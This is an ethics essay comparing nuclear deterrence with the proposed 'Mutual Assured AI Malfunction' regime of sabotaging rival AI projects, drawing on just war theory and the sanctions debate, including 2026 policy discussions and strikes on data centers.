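# Threatening a rival's economic future instead of its people's lives: the ethics of AI deterrence and economic coercion

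## What nuclear deterrence holds hostage and what AI deterrence would

Deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from acting by threatening to harm them if they do. Nuclear powers have deterred one another for most of the period since the Second World War by threatening to kill each other's populations. Since 2025, writers on security have discussed a newer form, AI deterrence, in which a state discourages a rival from building a dominant artificial intelligence system by threatening to disable the project or harm the rival in other ways. The immediate targets are computers and the buildings that house them. If the threat were carried out, the rival would lose money, time and the growth it had hoped for, but perhaps few people or none would die.

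Philosophers and theologians argued through much of the Cold War that the nuclear threat makes hostages of a whole people by threatening them with harm in order to control what their government does. Views differ on whether a threat to a nation's prosperity does the same. One view is that it does not, because a state can lose an AI project without anyone dying. A second view is that it does, because nobody can take away a country's prosperity without harming its people. A third view is that it depends on the means, since refusing to sell chips to a rival is different from blowing up the rival's chips.

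### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other's society even after being struck first. If a surprise attack could destroy the victim's missiles, each side would have a reason to attack before the other did. Once enough missiles can survive in submarines and hardened silos to level the attacker's cities, striking first gains nothing. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Congress in 1968 that the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter Moscow. The threat therefore included industry, but hydrogen bombs could not have destroyed the factories without also killing the workers.

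The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), compared mutual nuclear deterrence to the ancient custom of exchanging hostages. Hostages are useful only while they stay within reach. Missile defenses therefore came to look dangerous, because a side that could shield its cities might feel free to attack. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep such defenses very small, in effect promising each other to leave their own citizens exposed.

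### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for AI deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Its name and much of its structure come from MAD. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

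*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the premise that a dominant AI project threatens every rival's survival, whether or not the state running it keeps control. The paper's concern is superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state races to build superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, including states that had no part in the race. If the state keeps control, it might use the system to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build defenses that stop whatever missiles remain. The rivals' nuclear deterrents would then be worth little, an outcome the paper calls a strategic monopoly. Because both outcomes are bad for the rivals, the paper argues that they will act before the project is complete. This appeal to self-defense is the strongest moral argument for MAIM, but the paper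 is loose about what would trigger action. In most places the trigger is a threat to survival, but in one the paper says that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which is a much easier condition to meet.

Much of the argument for MAIM is a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy republished, restates it as the claim that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will therefore prevent it by force. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Since a forecast can be mistaken but not unjust, the moral question is about the advice they also give states on how to maintain the regime. They advise states to improve their means of sabotage, make plain to rivals what would provoke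 its use, and refrain from fortifying their own data centers, much as the parties to the 1972 treaty refrained from shielding their cities.

The threat comes in steps. An escalation ladder, in the language of strategists, is a list of hostile acts in order of gravity, and the one for MAIM runs from spying to something close to ordinary war. Hendrycks and colleagues name the kinds of action that belong on each rung. The losses in the right-hand column below are an inference from those actions. (A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model.)

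| Rung | Kind of action | What the target would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathering intelligence on a rival's AI projects | Secrecy, and perhaps part of its lead |
| Covert sabotage | Hidden interference with a training run or its hardware; theft of the trained model | Time, and money spent on a disappointing model; after a theft, sole possession of it |
| Overt cyberattack | Visible disruption of a data center or the power plant behind it | More time, some capital, and standing, since the world can see the failure |
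| Physical strike | Destruction of a data center or the power plant behind it | Capital on a large scale, the growth the site would have supported, possibly the lives of staff |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers; threats against assets unrelated to AI | Whatever the attacker chooses to threaten |

On the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, the main loss is time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. A state that suffered the AI equivalent might see only that its new model was worse than its engineers had expected. Its citizens would notice even less, because they would have lost an improvement in their lives that they had not yet had. Physical strikes would also destroy expensive facilities. To show that hiding a leading data center is hopeless, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that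 burying it would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make construction take three to five times as long. Those figures also give a rough sense of how much money is at stake.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, tries to keep people out of harm's way. It holds that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and it advises states to build large data centers in remote areas so that an attack would not hit a city, a principle it calls city avoidance. It also calls for inspections that would let a rival tell a destabilizing project from a data center that only runs consumer services. These measures are meant to confine any conflict to disabling AI programs "rather than escalating to the annihilation of populations". Both MAD and MAIM depend on leaving something exposed, but MAD exposes cities, while MAIM is meant to expose data centers far from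 where people live.

Two features of the proposal blur the contrast with nuclear deterrence. First, the top rung of its escalation ladder is a threat to "non-AI assets", which could mean a port, a refinery or a national power grid. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that states could threaten such assets to deter a project long before it goes online. That is a threat to harm the rival outside its AI project. Second, MAIM would add to MAD, not replace it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as an additional shared vulnerability. Two nuclear powers that began to sabotage each other's data centers would do so with their cities still under nuclear threat.

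### From a security strategy to an economic threat

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a security strategy. The idea that it threatens a nation's prosperity is an inference from what a state would lose if its rivals carried out the threat.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that automation will change the basis of a state's influence, which in the past was its wealth and the size of its population. A large collection of capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, so a country can turn capital directly into labor. On this account, power will depend on how good a country's AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. The paper calls chips the currency of economic power and suggests that nations with more of them could outcompete the rest. If this is right, destroying a country's chips would be something like destroying its labor force, although no worker would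 be hurt.

Another passage, on how people might gradually lose control of automated systems, describes an economy so dependent on AI that nobody can switch it off without risking collapse, since people's livelihoods would depend on it. The passage is not about sabotage, but the harm would hardly be smaller if a foreign government switched the systems off.

The economic reading is weaker for some rungs than for others. Sabotaging only a project to train a new model would deprive a country of possible future growth, but it would leave the existing economy intact, including the chips that already run its businesses. The reading fits best for physical strikes and for attacks on many data centers at once, which would damage machines that people already depend on. It also depends on the paper's prediction that chips "may" define a nation's power. If chips turn out to matter less than that, threatening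 them would hold less of a nation's prosperity hostage.

### The debate in Washington in 2026

Advisers close to the US government have begun to ask how such a threat might work in practice. The clearest example is *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on August 27, 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. He asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. AGI here means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but he does not predict that it will come.

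Three of the report's nine recommendations bear on coercion. The United States should make sure that its resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. It should conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. And it should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. None of the nine mentions military strikes. A government could run the exercise and conclude that it should never intervene. Theft would end China's monopoly on the technology but leave it with everything it had built. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels on AI with China, and he notes that the two countries' leaders discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up further talks.

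The talk of strikes comes from press coverage of the report and of an online event held a week after it appeared. The Star's article was headlined *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that a state that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", by physical infiltration or by cyberattack. The same article includes the line that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". At the event, according to press accounts, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify measures of this kind. This is a request for planning rather than a call for strikes, but the options he wants officials to study include the upper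 rungs of the MAIM ladder.

Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, replied that if the United States attacked Chinese data centers, China would retaliate with missiles against the American mainland, according to a report by the Taiwanese news outlet SETN, *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu is a commentator, and his words are not Chinese policy. Still, a public exchange about destroying machines led within days to a threat against the other country's home territory and the people there.

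Data centers are already targets for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target such sites, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. That motive is broader than the one behind MAIM, which gives a state reason to attack only once a rival makes a bid for dominance. A state that simply wants to harm a rival has reason to attack whenever a data center is valuable enough to its owner.

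The value of the economic future that AI deterrence would threaten is uncertain. Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, starting with faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. But he argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this could prove unworkable. If he is right, a country that lost its AGI project would lose a chance at growth, of unknown size. Stokes also doubts that AGI is as central for the AI community in China as it is in Silicon Valley. He warns that its arrival may be neither sudden nor easy to observe, so a state that threatened to act just before its rival succeeded might not know when to act.

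### Four objections to holding a population hostage

The just war tradition, the body of thought on when and how states may fight, contains two rules that apply to any of these threats. Discrimination forbids deliberate attacks on people who play no part in a threat. Proportionality forbids acts whose expected harm is excessive for the good they seek. An all-out nuclear attack on cities would break both rules. But a deterrent threat that works kills nobody, which its defenders have always said is the point. Critics therefore had to explain why a threat can be wrong even if no one ever carries it out. They gave four explanations, often without separating them. The differences matter for AI deterrence because some of the explanations don't require the threatened harm to be death.

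The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in "Deterrence and Deontology" (1985), examined the objection that nuclear deterrence involves intending harm to innocent people. The objection holds that using nuclear weapons against a population would be wrong, and that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do. A government that practices nuclear deterrence has such a conditional intention, so by this argument it already does wrong in peacetime. McMahan was skeptical that this amounts to an absolute ban rather than a serious reason that other reasons might outweigh. Gregory Kavka had earlier asked, in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), whether it can be right to intend a terrible act that one hopes never to do, if intending it prevents the occasion for it from arising.

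This reasoning applies to harms other than death, because an intention is right or wrong according to the act intended. If it would be wrong to ruin the livelihoods of innocent people, then it is wrong to intend to ruin them, though less gravely wrong than to intend to kill them. If a state may rightly disable a dangerous data center, it may also rightly intend to, and the objection does not apply. Whether the objection applies to a particular rung of the ladder therefore depends on whether the act threatened there would be permissible.

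Nuclear deterrence endangers people whatever anyone intends, because missiles can launch by accident and crises can escalate. Steven Lee's "The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence" (1985) treats deterrence as a kind of hostage-holding, in which one party puts innocent people at risk without their consent to control someone else. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka considered a principle against threatening large numbers of innocent people and imposing risks of death on them. He thought it too strict and relaxed it to rule out only disproportionate threats and risks.

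This objection depends more heavily on the risk of death than the others do. Kavka's principle refers specifically to death, and without that restriction it would condemn far too much. Central banks and trade ministries expose foreigners to economic risk all the time, and hardly anybody thinks they need those foreigners' permission. A threat that endangered only the speed of a rival's future growth would therefore be difficult to fault on this ground. The objection would clearly apply, however, to a threat against a power plant that also supplies a hospital, because cutting the power could kill patients.

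One charge against nuclear deterrence is that it uses people as tools. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, gave the most famous illustration of this in *The Just War* (1968). In his example, nobody dies on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver has discovered a baby tied to the front bumper. Ramsey thought this "no way to regulate traffic", however well it worked, because it makes the babies a mere means of restraining the drivers. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), found the example a little misleading because the babies are captives, while people under a nuclear threat go to work and raise families much as they would have otherwise. In Walzer's view, this is why deterrence is so easy to live with.

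Ramsey's complaint would still apply if a crash would wipe out the savings of a stranger, picked at random for each driver, instead of killing a baby. Fewer people would be horrified, but the stranger would still be used to control the driver's behavior. The complaint applies only if the prospect of the stranger's loss is what influences the driver. If a threat against an AI project would work equally well on a government whose citizens stood to lose nothing by it, then nobody is using the citizens, even if they become poorer.

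**Threatening people for what others decide.** Walzer imagines a state that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. He calls the policy repugnant, and thinks that nobody would admire the officials behind it even if they never had to kill anyone. The family and friends would be killed for another person's choice, as the inhabitants of a city would be killed for their government's. Lee similarly contrasts nuclear deterrence with criminal law, which threatens the would-be offender and leaves third parties alone. Walzer still thought that states might have to continue nuclear deterrence, although it was wrong, until they found another way to be safe. He believed that they lived in a permanent "supreme emergency", his term for a danger so extreme that it can override the ordinary rules.

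Threatening to punish people for what others do is still unjust when the punishment isn't death. A state that threatened to confiscate the homes of murderers' relatives would be doing the same sort of wrong on a smaller scale. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an occupying army to impose a "general penalty, pecuniary or otherwise" on a population for individuals' acts if the population is not jointly responsible for them. Evidently the drafters thought that a fine could be unjust in this way. The objection to such threats weakens as people's share in the decision grows. An engineer who works on a project to achieve AI dominance bears more responsibility for it than a murderer's cousin does for the murder, and a voter who supported the project is somewhere in between.

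### Economic sanctions

States have much more experience threatening one another's economies than one another's AI projects. They usually do it through economic sanctions, which restrict trade or finance to change another state's conduct. Collective sanctions are meant to hurt a state's economy as a whole. The standard example is the embargo that the United Nations Security Council placed on Iraq in August 1990, which cut off nearly all of the country's trade. Targeted sanctions are aimed at particular people, firms or goods tied to the policy the senders oppose, as when a government freezes a minister's bank accounts or bans the sale of missile parts. They came into favor in the late 1990s, largely because of the effects of the Iraq embargo.

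Threats against AI are neither clearly targeted nor clearly collective. American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China look targeted because they cover a single class of goods, and sabotage of one training run looks even more so. But restricting one good can affect a whole economy if enough of it depends on that good, as an oil embargo does. If chips become as important to the economy as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a state that withholds or destroys enough of them will impose something close to a collective sanction, whatever its intended target.

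## The case that threatening prosperity is not hostage-taking

The defense of economic threats comes in pieces. Scholars of sanctions wrote some of it in the 1990s, advocates of MAIM have written more since 2025, and the rest is ordinary just war reasoning about property and intention. Put together, it amounts to four arguments:

1. A person who loses goods loses less than a person who loses their life, and someone can repair or replace the goods. Nuclear deterrence threatens lives, while AI deterrence threatens mostly goods. AI deterrence is therefore the less grave threat, and it takes less to justify it.
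2. Discrimination protects innocent people from deliberate attack. A state that disables an AI project attacks a facility, and would be just as satisfied if nobody came to harm. It therefore takes no innocent people hostage.
3. Anyone may stop a serious danger at its source, if the force they use is necessary and proportionate. An AI project that would let one state dominate the others is such a source. Disabling it is therefore closer to defense than to reprisal, which means harming a wrongdoer's side in return for a wrong.
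4. A threat is easier to justify if the state behind it can carry it out a little at a time and stop when the rival gives way. Governments can tighten, suspend and lift economic pressure, but nobody can bring back a bombed city. Economic pressure can therefore stay proportionate where a nuclear attack could not.

### Lives and goods

Few people would dispute that killing people is worse than making them poorer. Death ends everything a person could have had, and no later payment can make it up to them. Many legal systems let people kill to save a life but not to save a car. Killing may be worse even when far more people would be made poorer. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching.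 Scanlon thinks the station must do so however many viewers there are. If small losses to many people don't add up to outweigh a grave harm to one, then making a billion people slightly poorer is not equivalent to killing some smaller number of them.

A threat to people's savings or homes can use them as tools just as a threat to their lives can, so it could still be hostage-taking even though the harm is less severe.

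The claim about repair is also weaker than it looks. The Amazon data centers that Iran hit in March 2026 were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports that some of the data loss is permanent. Amazon can replace its servers, but not the only copy of a company's records. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, point out that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out. But victims who can't identify the saboteur have nobody to claim compensation from.

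### Attacking a facility

The claim that an attacker targets only a facility relies on the doctrine of double effect, a principle that just war theorists adopted from Catholic moral theology. The doctrine holds that harm is easier to justify when it is foreseen but not intended. One test of intent is whether the plan would fail if nobody got hurt. Bombing a city to terrify its people would fail if the city were empty, but bombing a data center would succeed even if every employee had gone home.

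But the laws of war protect buildings as well as people. An attacker may strike only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes, applies this definition to data centers. One that runs military AI clearly qualifies. However, the contribution must be real or almost certain to come, and an attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian. A data center does not qualify merely because engineers once trained a military model there, before the armed forces began to use it.

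These rules are hard to apply to a superintelligence project, because its military use is mostly a prediction while the work is under way, and the finished model can run somewhere else. The rules also cover only armed conflict, so an attacker in peacetime would first need a justification for using force at all. SMEX, a digital rights group, takes the stricter position that data centers should not be lawful targets.

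Facilities also have people working in them. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that technicians at a data center with military users could lose their protection as civilians if keeping it running counts as taking a direct part in hostilities.

### Self-defense and the charge of coercion

If disabling an AI project is self-defense, it matters less whether the building that houses it is civilian. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the American research organization RAND described threats to sabotage AI development as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor. In their view, a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to keep some balance of power, and its threat can be a proportionate response.

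Hendrycks and Khoja add to the MAIM paper's warning about nuclear deterrents by arguing that rivals could not rely on a dominant state's promise of restraint. They write that Russia would take no comfort in American assurances. They think the most likely route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research entirely by themselves. This could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close, or produce a system that nobody controls. A state that waited for the first hostile act might then be unable to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore describe MAIM as preemption, whereas MAD relies on retaliation. The difference matters morally because a retaliatory strike on Moscow would not have saved anyone in Washington, but disabling a dangerous project might save the people it endangers.

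Still, the reply leaves open whether sabotage is coercive. A householder who points a gun at a burglar is unilaterally coercing the burglar, but may well be right to do so. Whether a state may unilaterally coerce its rival depends on what the rival is doing.

If a rival wants only growth, and is building AI to run factories and hospitals but nothing that would let it dominate anyone, threatening its prosperity cannot be justified as self-defense. A country does not attack its neighbors by growing faster than they do. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer rejects wars fought merely to preserve the balance of power. He allows a state to strike first only when its enemy shows a manifest intent to injure, is actively preparing in a way that makes the intent dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. A rival that wants only growth lacks the intent. But such a rival is harder to recognize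 if Hendrycks and colleagues are right to expect a nation's power to depend on its AI chips, because almost any large economic lead in AI would then be a strategic lead too.

A rival might also pursue superintelligence itself for the sake of growth. The self-defense argument is stronger here, because motives can change, foreigners can't verify them, and a system that escapes control is dangerous whatever its builders wanted. Philosophers call someone who endangers others through no fault of their own an innocent threat. Robert Nozick's example, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a person thrown down a well who will crush whoever is at the bottom. Philosophers disagree about whether the person at the bottom may kill the falling one, but hardly anybody would object to destroying a falling machine. So a state might be entitled to disable a project whose builders mean no harm. It could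 not call them aggressors, and it would presumably have to warn them, use the mildest means that would work, and perhaps compensate them.

It would also need good evidence of the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND critique, expects superintelligence to come through a thousand small steps and at different speeds in different fields, which would leave no obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, and say that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. But they add that if all other communication fails, a state can use early acts of sabotage to signal to a rival that it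 has crossed a line. Sabotage for that purpose is hard to describe as self-defense, which doesn't normally allow people to hurt someone to inform them of a rule.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes. They may be right, but states' acceptance of sabotage would not show that it was justified.

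A threatening state that is itself racing has a weaker case, because it can't consistently treat its rival's bid for dominance as aggression while using sabotage to protect its own. Accounts of MAIM differ on how far the threatener must hold back. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, describes a regime in which states limit their own AI development and threaten sabotage to make rivals do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also observes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make competitiveness one of the three parts of their recommended strategy, and their essay for TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage".

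The racing state's citizens are still in danger from the rival's project, and they haven't forfeited their right to protection. But force is defensive only if nothing milder would work, and a racing state could offer to stop if its rival does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States could make preventive war less likely by raising its adversaries' confidence that it would not trample them. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, although he also wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient. Any of these might fail, and Hendrycks and Khoja would say that assurances are bound to, but a state that has tried none of them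 has a weak case for calling sabotage necessary.

The self-defense argument is most convincing when the states making the threat have themselves given up the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for such states. Its notes allow military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, only as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and say that force should stop once the threat is gone. A state outside the treaty would still face coercion, but not from a single competitor hoping to win the race.

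### Remote sites and shared buildings

The MAIM paper proposes two measures to spare civilians. Building large data centers far from cities protects residents from explosions and fire, while inspections that let rivals leave consumer AI services alone protect the users of those services, who may live on another continent. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) note in *Data Centers at War* that such peacetime decisions may determine how much risk civilians face in war.

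Exempting consumer services works only if they don't share a building with the dangerous project. When Iranian drones caused fires and power outages at two of Amazon's general-purpose sites in the Gulf, people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. They would have lost it even if the buildings had stood in empty desert. Just Security found no public information on whether any army was using the sites, but UNIDIR points out that such sites often serve armies and civilians at once. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that putting military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes harm to civilians harder to contain.

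Lawyers disagree about how an attacker should treat the civilian part of a shared building. The United States and Israel hold that military use turns the whole building into a military objective, and that damage to the civilian servers inside doesn't count in judging proportionality. Under this view, consumer services in the same building as a military project would have almost no protection of their own. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count those servers as far as it can identify them, and must use a more precise method, such as a cyber operation, if one is feasible.

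Cloud providers can separate military users from civilian ones. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia, according to The Intercept (2026). But several of these sites are in large cities, so a physical strike would still endanger people nearby.

Governments also have reasons not to separate their most important AI projects from civilian services. A project that sits alone in a desert is easy to destroy. MAIM depends on that exposure, but Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that no attack could succeed. A state that fears sabotage may also gain by mixing the project with consumer services, since every civilian user makes an attack harder to justify. Technology could make separation harder without anyone intending it. *Against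 racing to AGI* predicts that frontier AI development will eventually no longer need big data centers, partly because developers will be able to spread training across many sites. An inspector would then have trouble finding a building that contained only the dangerous project.

### Lopez on refining sanctions

The most developed defense of adjustable economic pressure comes from the debate over sanctions. In *More Ethical than Not* (1999), the peace and conflict scholar George Lopez defended sanctions as "surgical tools" in reply to the philosopher Joy Gordon, who had likened them to siege warfare. Lopez considered Gordon's work a major contribution but thought it called for improving sanctions rather than abandoning them. He argued that sanctions had gone wrong because governments designed them without imagination and carried them out poorly. The multilateral sanctions of the late 1990s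 were already more finely tuned than those of a few years before. They were meant to change what leaders stood to gain or lose from policies that most of the world found abhorrent, and Lopez thought that more ethical sanctions would also be more likely to succeed.

Lopez defended targeted sanctions again in *In Defense of Smart Sanctions* (2012), after Gordon argued that they worked no better than the older kind and had not ended the humanitarian damage. He accused her of an "early '90s hangover", meaning that she judged all sanctions by Iraq, Yugoslavia and Haiti. But he did not defend every use of sanctions. In 2021 he published an article titled *Sanctions will kill and rarely win when implemented with ‘full force’*.

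Defenders of sanctions can fairly blame bad design when critics say sanctions are wrong in principle. But that answer can excuse any failure unless they can point to a design that works and that governments will use. A government under pressure to get results may instead prefer to apply sanctions at full force.

For AI, the argument fits export controls best. A government can license more chips one year and fewer the next. Sabotage is less adjustable, since a state can stop attacking but can't restore a burned data center. Even a chip ban is only partly reversible, because lifting it doesn't give back the years the rival spent without those chips, and in a race those years may decide the outcome. The milder options could also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile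 strikes alone.

### Deaths that nobody intends

A state that intends only to break machines or restrict trade must still weigh the deaths it can foresee. Just Security explains that, on either legal view of shared buildings, an attacker has to count injuries and deaths that follow indirectly from the damage. Defenders of economic threats therefore need to estimate how many people would die from losing electricity, medical care or income under each kind of action. A delayed training run may cause no deaths. A strike on a data center that hospitals rely on, or a sanction on a whole economy, would need a much more careful estimate.

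Defenders must also show that the coercing government would notice the deaths in time and be willing to ease the pressure. Deaths from poverty build up slowly, and officials can easily blame them on something else, such as the target government's own failings. If such deaths turn out to be numerous, the comparison with nuclear deterrence is between a great many deaths in a few hours and a smaller number spread over years, rather than between lives and goods.

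## The case that a nation's prosperity cannot be separated from its people

Joy Gordon, the philosopher Lopez was answering in 1999, denies that a government can wreck an economy and spare the people who live by it. She argues this in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999) and in a companion article, *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*. Woodrow Wilson called sanctions a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" while campaigning for the League of Nations. Gordon's complaint is, in effect, that people remembered sanctions as peaceful and silent but forgot that they were deadly.

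Gordon argues that collective sanctions resemble the siege of a city because they cut a whole society off from goods, and the shortages reach the least powerful first and policymakers last. She concludes that such sanctions violate the just war rule of discrimination, use innocent people as mere tools, and usually do more harm than good. Her main example was Iraq, where she believed sanctions had killed more than two hundred thousand young children, a figure later researchers have disputed. But she meant most of her argument to apply to milder sanctions too.

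### Sanctions as siege

In a siege, an army surrounds a city and waits for hunger to force its surrender. Civilians are "fed last, and only with the army's surplus" in Walzer's words, so they die before the soldiers do. The besieger wins through what Walzer calls "the fearful spectacle of the civilian dead". Gordon points out that this inverts the principle of discrimination, because the worst harm falls on the people the principle protects. Sanctions can have the same effect without an army, because if enough governments stop trading with a country, its people run short of the same things. Some smuggling usually continues under sanctions, as it did during sieges.

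Walzer did not condemn every siege. He thought that besiegers must let civilians leave, and that people who then chose to stay had accepted some of the danger. The law was less strict. Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, who commanded the German forces around Leningrad, threatened to shoot civilians who tried to escape through his lines. According to The Past's *War Classics*, judges at Nuremberg cleared him on this point because there were so many precedents. Sanctions can hardly ever meet Walzer's condition, because a hundred million people can't leave an economy the way a city's inhabitants can sometimes leave a siege. Still, the theory behind Gordon's comparison was less settled than it looks in her articles. In *A Response*, Walzer (1997) returned to sieges and conceded that a critic had found an inconsistency in his account of noncombatant immunity.

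Drew Christiansen, a Jesuit priest, and Gerard Powers rejected the comparison between sanctions and sieges in a 1995 essay. They argued that sanctions are a way of avoiding war, while a siege is a way of fighting one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* explains their view that the rules of war exist to keep fighting from becoming total war, and need not bind a government that is trying to avoid fighting.

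Gordon answers with a dilemma. If sanctions are like a siege, they are wrong for the same reason. If they are not, the government imposing them loses the excuses that war provides, since it can no longer say that its survival is at stake, and it can hardly justify starving children to uphold human rights. This argument works well against sanctions that enforce international norms, but less well against AI deterrence, whose defenders do say that survival is at stake.

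### Whom a government may target

A defender of collective sanctions might call civilian hardship a side effect, which the doctrine of double effect can excuse. Gordon replies that sanctions work by causing this hardship, since sanctions that left the economy unharmed would count as a failure. She notes that when sanctions don't work, people often complain that they were not "tight" enough.

This is a good reply when sanctions rely on punishment, which inflicts harm so that a government will choose to give up its policy. It is weaker when they rely on denial, which stops the policy whether or not the government changes its mind. In 2011, governments froze Libya's state funds to keep Muammar Gaddafi from paying mercenaries, and hardship among ordinary Libyans would not have helped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example but argues that a collective embargo is unjustified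 even as denial. Walzer's version of double effect requires an attacker to reduce the harm it foresees, even at some sacrifice to itself, and an embargo on everything does nothing to reduce that harm. An embargo limited to weapons or chips might meet the requirement.

Some people in the target state may still be fair targets. Pierce (1996), in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions*, includes those who planned and organized the objectionable policy and those who carry it out. Winkler, in *Just Sanctions*, includes nearly the same people, and the political scientist Mark Amstutz adds the elites who support the government. All three reject collective sanctions and accept some targeted ones. For a project to achieve AI dominance, their tests would cover the officials who ordered it, the executives who run it and the engineers who do the work, but not a bus driver whose city hoped to run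 its buses on the resulting model.

Pierce also uses the case of Haiti to argue that sanctions, like force, physically harm innocent people, and that a small military operation is sometimes preferable. By the same reasoning, a state might do better to sabotage one data center than to impoverish the country around it.

Patrick Clawson would widen the target to the whole population, because he holds citizens accountable for their government's policies. But small children are not accountable, and almost every country has some people who oppose their government. The legal scholar Lori Damrosch gives a better reason to resist Gordon. She thinks that enforcing some laws, such as the ban on genocide, matters enough to justify harming innocent people, provided that the enforcers keep the harm as low as they can. Advocates of MAIM could argue that preventing a runaway superintelligence matters as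 much. But they would then be arguing that the threat's purpose justifies harming innocent people, and could no longer claim that it takes none hostage.

### Using people to move their government

Drawing on Immanuel Kant, Gordon applies Ramsey's charge to collective sanctions, arguing that they treat innocent people as a mere means because they use those people's suffering to persuade someone else. The suffering need not be severe. In an example from the Prindle Institute (2022), someone who threatens to sabotage a child's grades unless the parents pay is plainly using the child.

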